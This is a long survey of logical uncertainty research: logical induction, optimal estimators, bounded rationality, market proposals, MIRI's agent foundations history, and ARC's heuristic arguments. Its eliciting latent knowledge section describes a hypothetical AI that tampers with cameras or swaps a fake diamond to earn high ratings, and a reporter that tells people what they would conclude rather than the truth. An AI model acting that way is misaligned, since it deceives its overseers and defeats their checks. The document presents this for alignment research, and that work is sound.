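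The method of choosing a probability that a known betting strategy can't beat was about a decade old. Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer called it defensive forecasting in 2005. Their forecaster faces a sceptic whose bets depend continuously on the forecast. The forecaster announces 1 if the sceptic would bet on the event at every probability, and 0 if the sceptic would always bet against it. Otherwise, continuity guarantees that there is a probability at which the sceptic doesn't bet, and the forecaster announces that. By merging many betting strategies into one sceptic, the forecaster can pass many statistical tests at once, including calibration, which requires, for example, that events forecast at 30% happen about 30% of the time.

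Garrabrant and colleagues don't mention defensive forecasting in their survey of earlier work. They cite a 2012 paper on prediction markets by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock for the use of markets. Their own contribution was to price every sentence of a formal language at once, where the sentences are logically connected and the answers may arrive after any delay or never.

### What follows from the criterion

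*Logical Induction* lists 17 properties that people had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm for two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit, and derived ten others from the logical induction criterion. Most of the proofs show that if a market lacked the property, some trader could profit from that.

The price of every sentence converges, because if it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are also coherent. If a theorem's price settled at 95 cents, a trader could gain 5 cents a day by buying it. If the limits broke the addition rule for two incompatible sentences, a trader could buy the cheaper side and sell the more expensive one. Demski's prior already had a coherent limit, so the more important results are about what happens before the limit.

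One of these concerns sequences of theorems that are easy to write down but hard to prove. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each input n, the sentence "on input n the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program, though this may take far longer than n days. Even so, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to $1. If it kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof, and make more than 5 cents on each. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

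The prices also become consistent with logical relations between sentences that nobody can yet settle. In the same example, the probabilities of the outputs 0, 1 and 2 on input n tend to add up to 1 by day n, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling all three together. This answers the main objection to the Benford algorithm, but the correction takes time. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that on day 17 a logical inductor might still give ψ a probability of 1% and "φ and ψ" a probability of 12%.

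The result about π extends to some sequences in which the frequency of true sentences never converges. Suppose one remote digit of π decides whether a single sentence is true, another decides the next 10 together, another the next 100, and so on. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give every sentence a probability of 50%. After a billion true sentences in a row, the reasoner will look badly calibrated, even though each probability was sensible. A stronger version of the theorem shows that a logical inductor's prices still tend to 50% here, but its calibration is only guaranteed to look good infinitely often, with possibly very long bad stretches in between.

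Non-dogmatism holds in the limit. If the axioms don't refute φ, its limiting price is above 0. If the price converged to 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, and so on. It would spend at most $1 on unlimited shares in a sentence that is true in some plausible world. A stronger theorem covers infinitely many sentences at once. It implies that the axioms of set theory, if consistent, have a positive probability of all being true together.

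A logical inductor is computable and coherent in the limit, and no process with both properties can satisfy Gaifman's condition. It never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is free of contradictions. For any computable function f, however, it becomes confident by day n that no proof of a contradiction has f(n) symbols or fewer.

The framework also gives estimates of numbers. Let X be a definite but unknown quantity between 0 and 1, such as the average output of a given neural network over all its inputs, suitably rescaled. The expected value of X on day n is

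Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [ Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(X > (n−1)/n) ].

On day 4, for example, prices of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 give an estimate of 2.1/4 = 0.525. The estimates become consistent with one another. If the axioms prove that Zₙ = aXₙ + bYₙ for every n, then the difference between Eₙ(Zₙ) and aEₙ(Xₙ) + bEₙ(Yₙ) tends to 0, since a trader could exploit a lasting gap.

Finally, a logical inductor trusts its own future beliefs. If f(n) is a later day, then

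Eₙ(Xₙ) − Eₙ("E_f(n)(Xₙ)") → 0,

so today's estimate is already close to today's forecast of the later estimate. If the later estimate were predictably higher, a trader could buy now and sell then. A related theorem says, roughly, that if a logical inductor assumes it will later give φ more than 95%, it should give φ at least about 95% under that assumption today. The theorem blurs the cut-off slightly to allow for self-reference. If φ is "my price on that later day will be below 50%", then φ is certainly false when the later price is 50% or more, however high that price is.

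### Limits of the guarantees

None of these results gives a date by which the prices must be good. If the digits of π are unpredictable, the theorem implies that the price on day n of "the 10ⁿth digit of π is a 7" tends to 10% as n grows. It doesn't imply that the price is close to 10% by day 100, when the claim is about the 10¹⁰⁰th digit. The criterion places no constraint on any particular day. If all of a logical inductor's prices were set to 0 on day 23, it would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited money from one bad day.

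No general deadline can be computed, however good the analysis. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence φ and every margin, a day after which the price of φ would stay within that margin of $1 if φ were provable. One could then decide whether any given φ is provable by searching for a proof while checking the price after each deadline. If φ has no proof, non-dogmatism keeps its limiting price below $1, so a check will eventually find the price outside the margin, which shows that φ is unprovable. Since no program can decide provability in general, no program can compute these deadlines.

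The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. Before it accepts a list of prices, the algorithm as written checks the combined trader's gain under every assignment of truth values to the sentences involved. With 100 sentences, that is about 10³⁰ assignments, and it may have to try any number of lists. MIRI called the algorithm "computable (though inefficient)", and Garrabrant and colleagues said they did not intend logical inductors for practical use. They compared their result to Solomonoff induction, which is uncomputable but resembles practical methods that combine the advice of many predictors. They hoped that a market of simple traders in a narrow domain might also work well, but left this for others to test.

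Some researchers have objected that the definition is too weak because it applies to one deductive process at a time. Suppose the process announces the results of a series of coin tosses as well as theorems, and the coin alternates between heads and tails. A market with this pattern written into its program could price every toss correctly from the first day and meet the criterion without having learned anything. If the coin instead repeated heads, heads, tails, the same market would keep predicting alternation and lose money forever. On this view, the definition should require universality, meaning that the same program must satisfy the criterion for any deductive process it is given.

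This is a fair criticism of the definition but not of the algorithm, which works for any deductive process it is given as input. The theorems still hold for a market designed around a single process, as long as the market is used with that process. A separate criticism is that the criterion is too strict. Some trader could exploit even a market that posted a logical inductor's limiting prices from the first day and never changed them. A looser criterion allows constant prices. Unpublished work, mostly by Sam Eisenstat, suggests that the looser and stricter criteria are equivalent once universality is part of the definition, which would make universality the more important of the two issues.

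A bigger problem for anyone who wants one particular question answered is that nobody can direct a logical inductor toward it. A mathematician interested in Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has no way to make the algorithm prioritize related sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues left this as an open problem.

The mathematician also can't give the logical inductor an argument to consider. It receives only a growing list of sentences from the deductive process, and these might as well be of the form "number 92305 or number 19666 is true". Some traders bet in line with the argument about logarithms behind the Benford test, but their weight depends on their place in the list of traders, not on the quality of the argument. Their profits depend only on how their bets turn out, so a trader that derives 30.1% from the argument does no better than one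 with the number hard-coded.

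## Logical uncertainty research after 2016

Later researchers kept the logical inductor's test against all efficient programs but changed what the programs compete over. Vanessa Kosoy, who was also associated with MIRI, published a rival theory in August 2016, a month before *Logical Induction* appeared.

### Errors that no efficient test can predict

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) starts with a friend offering odds of 10 to 1 that the number on a passing car's plate, 7614829, isn't prime. About 6.3% of numbers of this size are prime. This one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the chance by a factor of 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 = 3.75, to about 24%. (Kosoy rounds down and gets 22%.) The bet is therefore worth taking at those odds, even though the number is not prime (it equals 271 × 28,099).

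A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence, including "there are no odd perfect numbers". Kosoy doubted that a probability for such a claim means much, because nobody knows how long a bet on it would take to settle. Kosoy's theory instead covers families of questions, where each family has a probability distribution from which its questions are drawn. This set-up belongs to average-case complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are on typical inputs.

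Let f(x) be the right answer to question x, written as 1 or 0, and let P(x) be an efficient program's estimate. P is optimal if every other efficient program Q satisfies

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε,

where E is the average over random questions and ε becomes negligible as the questions get larger. A stricter condition concerns patterns in the errors. For every efficient program S that gives each question a score between −1 and 1,

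|E[(P(x) − f(x)) · S(x)]| ≤ ε.

Suppose P gives 24% to every number that isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Let S be 1 for the multiples of 7 among these numbers and 0 for every other number. P is 24 percentage points too high on each of these multiples, so the average is above zero and P fails. To pass, P must also check for divisibility by 7.

The two conditions are closely related. If the average in the second one is c, then replacing P with P − cS lowers the mean squared error by at least c², so an average of 0.1 means the error could fall by at least 0.01. If an estimator's error is within ε of the lowest possible, the average therefore can't exceed √ε in absolute value. ARC later set a similar condition for its own estimators.

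The number plate is only an illustration, because an efficient program can run a fast primality test. The theory is meant for questions with no such shortcut. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, Kosoy can construct yes-or-no questions for which answering 50% every time is optimal.

Optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under suitable conditions they are well calibrated, and the estimates for two incompatible answers sum to the estimate that one or the other is correct. If knowing the answer to one yes-or-no question does not help an efficient program answer another, multiplying the two estimates gives an optimal estimate that both answers are yes. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem agree closely on average. The limits on computation therefore nearly determine the estimates, whereas Hacking's and Gaifman's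 proposals did not.

An optimal estimator exists for every problem only if programs may use "advice", a short string computed beforehand with no limit on computation. Kosoy also gives a construction for problems in which a program can generate random questions and estimates of their answers that are right on average. It collects a set of these examples, runs every program up to a certain length on all of them, and uses the program with the smallest squared error. For programs of up to 20 bits, it tries about 2 million programs on 160,000 examples. The method generalises from cases, as the Benford algorithm did, and cannot use an argument about why the answer should be what it is.

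### Agents that auction their decisions

The clearest descendant of logical induction is *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), which is about making choices and credits logical induction as part of its inspiration. The paper considers the obvious approach, in which an agent takes whichever option has the highest expected payoff according to a logical inductor. This fails because of counterfactuals, as Garrabrant had pointed out in 2017. The agent gets no evidence about the payoffs of options it never takes, so a mistakenly low estimate can last forever. Occasional random choices would help, but Oesterheld and colleagues did not want a definition of rationality that requires people to randomise.

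Their agent faces a sequence of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then learns what it actually received. A hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The theory places two conditions on the agent:

- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the rewards must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

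An auction satisfies both. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but can't bid more than it owns. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and collects the reward. The agent uses the winning promise as its estimate of the reward.

Suppose one option pays the value of a remote binary digit of π and the other pays 0.4 for certain. A hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.48 gains 0.02 on average each time it wins. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 from the same digit loses 0.4 on average, so with 5 units it can make that promise only about ten times.

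A good hypothesis might also go broke through bad luck, so the agent gives every hypothesis a small allowance. For example, hypothesis number i could receive 2⁻ⁱ/t units in round t. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so the agent never stops testing those that promise more than it expects. But the combined allowance of all hypotheses grows slowly, reaching about 14 units after a million rounds. No hypothesis can go into debt, so by then the agent's estimates can exceed its rewards by at most about 14 units in total, which is negligible per round.

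This approach resembles logical induction, introduced in 2016, with hypotheses in place of traders. Like a logical inductor, the agent learns to value an unpredictable digit of π correctly. In the example above, it learns to choose the digit over the certain payment, but it would learn to take the payment if it were 0.6.

The new theory doesn't assign probabilities to sentences, so it loses the results about coherence. Oesterheld and colleagues left open whether a modified criterion could restore them. But the agent takes much less computation to run than the logical inductor's algorithm, because it needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses it considers.

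The theory also handles decisions in which an option's reward depends on the agent's own program. Suppose option A gives a reward of ½, while option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. A logically omniscient agent that maximises its reward can't exist in this case. If it knew that it would choose A, B would have the higher reward, and if it knew that it would choose B, A would. The auctioning agent avoids this contradiction. A hypothesis that recommends A and predicts a reward of ½ is always correct, so the agent must eventually average at least ½. B gives nothing whenever the agent chooses it, so the agent ends up choosing A almost every time.

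Two of these agents can learn to cooperate with each other in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. But the theorem doesn't imply that they will, because it also allows them to settle on nearly any other pattern of play that gives each agent more than it could guarantee alone.

The guarantees still hold only in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, and that no theory can determine what odds someone should accept on Goldbach's conjecture.

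### Bets on claims that no finite check settles

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, propose a market as an alternative to logical induction. An ordinary prediction market can handle "Bob will die" by paying out if he dies, and "Bob is immortal" by paying at once and taking the money back if he dies. Neither arrangement works for "there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2", because no finite search for pairs can confirm or refute it.

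A logical inductor does assign probabilities to such claims, but Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object to how it works. It enforces the rules for "and", "or" and "not" but has no built-in rule for "some" and "every", so one of its plausible worlds may make "some number has property Q" true and every instance of it false. It also takes a set of axioms as given, whereas they think a market should provide a reason to trust its axioms, ideally that traders who rely on them make money. They add that logical inductors don't extend easily to claims outside formal logic.

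Checking a claim only for numbers up to t, and letting t grow, can give the wrong answer. The claim "there is a largest number" is true of the numbers up to any t but false of the numbers as a whole. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable payment rule converges to the right answer for all sentences once "some" and "every" alternate often enough.

They instead turn each claim into a game, adapting an idea from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. One such claim is "for every n there is a prime p above n such that p + 2 is also prime". One player, the Falsifier, names a finite set of values for n, perhaps only 1,000. The other, the Verifier, replies with a finite set of candidates for p, perhaps only 1,019. A calculation then shows that 1,019 and 1,021 are both prime, so the Verifier wins $1. A share in the claim is the right to play as the Verifier, and its price is what traders will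 pay for that right. The traders are again efficient programs with limited wealth, but they must now choose moves as well as place orders.

No trader can exploit this market, and every price converges. If the Verifier has a computable strategy that beats every computable opponent, the price tends to $1. If the claim about pairs of primes is true, the Verifier has such a strategy, because it can search upwards from n until it finds a pair. The price therefore tends to $1 even if the axioms can't prove the claim, whereas a logical inductor's limiting price would stay below $1 in that case.

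A logical inductor's price for a statement can also tend to $1 when no computable strategy can find the numbers the statement claims exist. One example is "for every program there is a number n such that the program either stops within n steps or never stops", whose price tends to $1 because it is true and easy to prove. A computable strategy that found a suitable n for every program would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible. The theorem about the game therefore doesn't determine where the price will settle.

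Calculating the prices is simpler than in logical induction. Each trader bids on each sentence separately, so the price is the point at which a falling demand curve crosses zero, and finding it doesn't require Brouwer's theorem. Traders who want the prices of related sentences to be consistent must work that out themselves. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh left the limiting prices for later work. They also discuss bets on facts that nobody will ever observe directly, such as who committed a crime, citing a 2021 ARC report by Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra.

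### Little direct use in machine learning

Few if any researchers seem to have applied logical induction directly to trained neural networks, even in 2025 and 2026. Oesterheld and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether their theory could help build better real-world systems, but gave no example.

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), the closest recent work, argues that training a language model, a network that predicts text, approximates Solomonoff's weighting of programs, and that the model's predictions approximate Solomonoff's. The theory suggested that users should choose the worked examples for a prompt from those on which the model is least confident. In tests on sorting texts into categories, this worked better than choosing those on which it was most confident, especially for smaller models.

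This connects an idealised reasoner to deep learning, but it isn't a theory of logical uncertainty. Solomonoff's ideal predictor has unlimited computing power, so it doesn't need to guess what a known program will output.

One likely reason for the lack of applications is that a logical inductor would add little in practice. To assign probabilities to claims about a network's average output, it would have to learn from cases that the deductive process had already settled by running the network. Monte Carlo sampling can estimate the average from the same kind of cases far more quickly.

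### The end of the team at MIRI

MIRI was giving up the research programme behind logical induction by the time the last of these papers appeared. In a January strategy update, MIRI (2024) described agent foundations as its focus from 2013. Between 2017 and 2020, it worked mainly on a different, engineering-heavy programme, which its leadership later judged to have largely failed. The agent foundations team continued at the same size, but MIRI did not try to expand it in 2021 and 2022.

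The update put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI's leaders thought it very unlikely that alignment research would succeed in time, and the public response to ChatGPT and similar systems had made government action look more achievable. Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed in a footnote, saying that research was where MIRI had most to offer in the longer run. Thiergart suggested using MIRI's experience in agent foundations to develop frameworks for safety standards.

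*April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) reported that MIRI was still supporting several technical programmes. That June, MIRI announced that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected such work to produce significant results soon enough, given how fast AI was advancing. The leadership had considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's financial sponsorship. The announcement praised the team's work and did not mention any failed result, so MIRI seems to have made the decision mainly because it thought time was short.

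In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) reported being out of work for over a month and asked readers for donations. Demski planned to continue working on agent foundations, particularly the question of when an agent that can modify itself will preserve its safety properties. Demski also reported feeling burned out by highly secretive work at MIRI and suggested that secrecy had slowed the research by cutting it off from feedback. Secrecy would also have limited what other groups could learn from MIRI's later work.

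None of the team appears to have joined ARC. ARC lists five full-time researchers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer), and none of them came from MIRI's agent foundations team. Christiano was not at ARC when the team broke up. The newsletter that announced the team's departure also reported his appointment as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body.

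Three of the former members, Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, joined Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni at Resolution in 2026, as Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus founded Resolution as a non-profit to work on alignment theory with heavy use of AI. Gillen names logical induction as part of the tradition the team wants to continue, but their current projects concern concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory.

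In its launch post, Resolution also expresses interest in heuristic arguments, which ARC developed. The post lists them separately from agent foundations, which it puts under game theory, and none of its examples of how research areas could help one another directly links the two.

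## Heuristic arguments and the presumption of independence, 2021 to 2022

ARC came to mathematical estimation through a question about training. In ARC's first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to get a trained model to report what it knows when the cameras and other sensors that people rely on may show a false picture. ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

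### The vault and the camera

In the main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault, which has more sensors and moving parts than a person could operate. A prediction model uses the camera footage so far to predict what the camera will show if the system takes a given series of actions. People rate some of the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

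A video of the diamond on its pedestal gets a high rating. Some plans produce that video by stopping the thief, and others by swapping in a fake diamond or tampering with the camera. People who see only the video can't tell the difference. Extra cameras help until the system finds a plan that fools those too. But a model that correctly predicts the footage from a rigged camera must be using information about the rigging, so it contains the information people need.

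The obvious way to find out what the prediction model knows is to add a second output, called the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct answers only for break-ins simple enough for them to follow, and training on those answers could produce either of two reporters, since both would answer perfectly. A "direct translator" reads the answer off the prediction model's own representation of events, while a "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video. When a break-in is too complicated for people to follow, the direct translator still reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the people who supply the answers ever make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it makes the same mistakes.

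Christiano and colleagues tested proposals like this through a game between a builder, who suggests a training method, and a breaker, who looks for a case in which it fails. The case only has to be possible, because they wanted a method that works in the worst case. They tried richer training data and ways of favouring the direct translator during training, but found counterexamples to those as well. They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022.

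The two reporters give the same answers in training for different reasons, so a method that could identify the reasons might separate them. In November 2022, Christiano, Xu and Eric Neyman published *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which lists this as one of two uses for heuristic arguments. A model may predict that a camera will show a smiling face because it predicts a smiling person will be in the room, or because it predicts someone will tamper with the camera. Christiano and colleagues hoped that a heuristic argument for the prediction would differ between the two cases. The other use was to estimate the probability of failures that are too rare for testing to find, or that happen only in situations developers can't easily sample.

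They doubted that either of the existing alternatives to testing would be enough. Interpretability research tries to help people understand what a network is doing, but some networks may not work in a way that people can understand. Formal verification looks for a proof that a network behaves as it should, but finding one may be infeasible even for simple properties of very small networks. A computer could check a heuristic argument, as it can check a proof, but later arguments could overturn the conclusion. The paper is nearly all mathematics. In *ARC paper*, a summary by an outside researcher, Jenner (2022) recommended the earlier report over it to readers who had read neither.

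### Counting twin primes

A twin prime pair is two primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose we want to count the pairs up to some large number N. By the prime number theorem, a random number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, and the same is true of x + 2. Calculating the probability that both are prime is extremely hard.

The presumption of independence fills this gap. When nothing is known about how two events are related, it estimates the probability of both by multiplying their separate probabilities:

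P(x and x + 2 are both prime) ≈ 1/ln N × 1/ln N = 1/ln²N.

This gives about N/ln²N pairs up to N, or 5,239 pairs up to one million.

The estimate is open to revision, and in this case there are good reasons to revise it. Every prime above 2 is odd. If x is odd then so is x + 2, which makes x + 2 twice as likely to be prime. Larger primes have the opposite effect. The chance that 3 divides neither x nor x + 2 is 1/3, whereas independence would make it 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so this correction multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The corrections for 2, 3, 5, 7 and all the other primes come to

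2 × 3/4 × 15/16 × 35/36 × … ≈ 1.32.

They raise the estimate by about 30%, to 6,917 pairs up to one million. The true number is 8,169. Most of the remaining gap arises because smaller numbers are prime more often than numbers near a million. Using 1/ln²x for each x instead of 1/ln²N for all of them gives 8,248, within 1% of the true number.

The expected number of pairs grows without limit as N grows. If the pairs are independent, there are infinitely many of them with probability 1. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many such pairs. Proving it is much harder than estimating the number of pairs, because a proof has to rule out every pattern the estimate might have overlooked. Mathematicians have proved only that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. Julia Stadlmann lowered that distance from 246 to 240 without AI. Shortly afterwards,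 in September 2026, an AI company lowered it to 186, as theHigherGeometer (2026) reported on the social network Mathstodon.

Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways an estimate like this can be wrong. The first is chance. Their rough calculation predicts about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but finding none or several would not be very surprising, and there are in fact four. The second is that the estimate may leave out a connection that would change it entirely if someone noticed it.

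The same reasoning applied to the pair x and x + 1 predicts about N/ln²N pairs of consecutive primes up to N and infinitely many in total, again with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The "probability 1" accounts for chance but not for the possibility that the reasoning overlooks something.

Fermat's last theorem is a less obvious case from real mathematics. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. For n = 4 and a = 6, there are 1,296 numbers from 6⁴ + 1 to 2 × 6⁴. Six of them have the form 6⁴ + b⁴ with b from 1 to 6, and one, 7⁴, is a fourth power. If the two properties are unrelated, the chance that a number has both is about 6/1,296, or 0.5%. Adding up such chances over every a gives a 2.8% probability that the equation has any solution for n = 4. Checking a = 6 and finding no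 solution lowers this to 2.3%. After a modest number of such checks, the probability that there is no solution for any n above 3 rises to 99.99%.

For n = 3, the same method predicts infinitely many solutions, including about three among values up to a million, but there are none. It fails because a formula turns any solution for cubes into a larger one. Careful analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Anyone who learns this should lower the probability of a solution from 1 to 0. But the basic method gives the right answer for a similar equation that Leonhard Euler got wrong. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions, while the method predicts infinitely many that are very far apart. Noam Elkies found a solution in 1988, and the smallest one has d = 422,481.

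### Tao's heuristics and random primes

None of this reasoning was new. Christiano and colleagues present it as a restatement and credit a 2012 blog post in which Terence Tao set out two heuristics for treating facts about numbers as if they were random events. The basic heuristic is to treat events as independent unless there is an obvious reason for a strong correlation between them. The advanced heuristic is to account for any known connection between events and then treat them as otherwise independent. The 30% correction for twin primes is an example of the advanced heuristic. Christiano and colleagues proposed no change to either heuristic, but aimed to make both exact enough for a computer to apply. This included the judgement about what counts as a reason to expect a correlation, which Tao left to the mathematician.

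Number theorists already had a more exact method for questions about primes. In the 1930s, the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér proposed comparing the primes with a random set that includes each whole number x above 1 with probability 1/ln x. If a statement is almost certainly true of the random set, it is probably true of the primes. Cramér's model gives the uncorrected estimate of N/ln²N for twin primes. It also gives N/ln²N for pairs of consecutive whole numbers that are both prime, although 2 and 3 are the only such pair, so mathematicians still have to judge when the model applies.

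Allowing people to correct the model doesn't solve the problem. If they could prove any fact about the primes and then treat the primes as a random set for which that fact holds, they could support any conclusion by choosing the facts carefully. Using a separate model for every subject would also leave unexplained what the models have in common, and some subjects have no established model.

One of the paper's examples concerns 15 balls that start at random positions on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving in a random direction at one metre per second. Nobody can track the exact distribution of their 60 positions and velocities. If the balls are independent, however, tracking the distribution for a single ball is enough, and within 20 seconds that ball is almost equally likely to be on either half. The chance that most of the balls are on the left is therefore about 50%.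 The same method would work for 10²⁰ gas molecules, which no computer could simulate one by one. The method leaves out the possibility that all 15 balls are moving almost straight up and down the left half without ever meeting. After a long time, that possibility accounts for most of the small remaining bias to the left.

Christiano and colleagues tested how widely such arguments apply by sampling Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing argument from the presumption of independence for more than 75% of the conjectures, and that Cramér's model would cover about 30%. They judged the arguments themselves, and warned that without a formal standard they could not tell how easy it would be to argue just as convincingly for something false.

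### The heuristic estimator

A program that checks proofs takes a statement and a supposed proof, and answers "true", "false" or "don't know". The corresponding program for heuristic arguments is a heuristic estimator, written

Ẽ(X, π₁, π₂, …, πₙ).

A heuristic estimator is an efficient program that takes a definition of some number X and a set of arguments π₁ to πₙ, and always outputs a best guess for X, even when the set is empty. Estimating the probability of a statement is a special case. The estimator takes a set of arguments because no single argument settles the value of X. If Alice gives a reason to think X is large and Bob gives a reason to think it is small, a good estimate takes both into account.

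Combining arguments can take some ingenuity. Suppose every road between 30 towns has a number attached to it, and the weight of a tour that visits each town once is the product of the numbers on its roads. There are about 10³¹ tours, so nobody can add up their weights directly. A crude estimate, S₀, multiplies the number of tours by the weight that a typical set of 30 roads would have. A second estimate takes account of the fact that a tour leaves every town exactly once, and a third that it enters every town exactly once. If these two facts have independent effects, the combined estimate is

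S = S_leave × S_enter / S₀.

If S₀ is 100 and the other two are 200 and 150, S is 300. Christiano and colleagues found that this estimate worked well for many random networks but did worse than S₀ when a few roads had very large numbers. They traced the failure to an overlooked connection between the leaving rule and the entering rule. The calculation picks roads at random, and picking the same heavy road twice breaks both rules at once. With a correction for repeated roads, the combined estimate was usually better than either of the two that went into it.

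The paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have:

- The estimate of a fixed number is that number, so Ẽ(7) = 7.
- Estimates add up. Given the same arguments, Ẽ(aX + bY) = aẼ(X) + bẼ(Y) for any fixed numbers a and b.
- The estimator respects proofs. For any proof that X ≥ 0, there is a matching argument that keeps the estimate of X from falling below 0, whatever other arguments come with it.
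- An argument that is irrelevant to X doesn't change the estimate of X.
- Repeating the arguments or changing their order makes no difference.
- If none of the arguments gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, Ẽ(XY) = Ẽ(X)Ẽ(Y).

The properties about irrelevant arguments and independence are informal because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think two quantities are related.

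A simple estimator that fails illustrates the requirements on the list. Its arguments are proofs that a quantity X lies between two bounds, and its estimate of X is the midpoint of the tightest bounds proved so far. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, but their definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator gives ½ for AB, although ¼ would be more sensible, as for two unrelated coin tosses. It also gives ½ for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). The four estimates add up to 2, but the four products always add up to 1, because exactly one of them is 1 and the others are 0.

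Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties, and thought that even all six might not be enough. They also wanted the estimator to accept the informal arguments that mathematicians find convincing. Each such argument should have a formal version that moves the estimate to the expected value and keeps it there, even if someone adds other arguments intended to mislead. One test case is SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits. If its outputs behave like independent coin tosses, any given input produces 256 zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, and the chance that at least one of the 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit inputs produces them is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. A good argument for changing the 2⁻²⁵⁶ estimate significantly would be a major discovery in cryptography, so an estimator that is easily persuaded to change it is probably accepting bad arguments. Because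 a programmer could pass any fixed list of test cases by writing the answers into the estimator, ARC planned to keep a large private set for testing.

### Valid arguments that mislead

No estimator can guarantee that every valid argument will improve its estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, with nothing to suggest which, so the estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

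Such accidents tend to cancel out over many arguments chosen without bias, but someone trying to mislead can choose arguments that make the accidents add up. Proof checking doesn't have this problem, because a valid proof is equally good whoever supplies it.

It might seem that enough arguments would eventually repair the damage. The paper gives a counterexample. Let f(x) be +1 or −1 for each whole number x, without any visible pattern, and let

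X = f(1)/1^(2/3) + f(2)/2^(2/3) + f(3)/3^(2/3) + …

If the signs behave like coin tosses, this sum is almost certainly finite, with a typical size of about 1.9, because the positive and negative terms largely cancel. An argument here is a calculation of f for one number. Someone who presents only the positive terms among the first 300,000 or so can push the estimate to about 100. An opponent can then push it below −100 with negative terms from further along. The two can alternate like this forever because the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone to minus infinity.

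Christiano and colleagues considered two remedies. The first is to estimate a quantity with a provable bound, such as X cut off at −1 and 1, but the estimate then swings forever between nearly −1 and nearly 1. The second is to let two debaters take turns, one arguing for a high value and the other for a low value. This fails when f(x) is instead 2 for a third of all numbers and −1 for the rest, which still averages 0. Each argument for a high value can reveal a 2, while each argument for a low value reveals only a −1. The high debater's examples lie further along the series, where the terms are smaller, but this doesn't offset the difference, so the estimate grows without limit.

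A full solution would take into account how the arguments were chosen. If a debater who wants a high estimate can find only a weak argument, that is evidence for a low value. A heuristic estimator can't use this evidence, because it receives the arguments without information about their source. In defence, the authors argue that the examples all involve badly behaved quantities, such as sums that are finite only because of cancellation. They accept that if ordinary quantities had the same problem, the estimator's answers to the test cases would never converge, which would cast doubt on the whole project.

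### Inductive and deductive estimates

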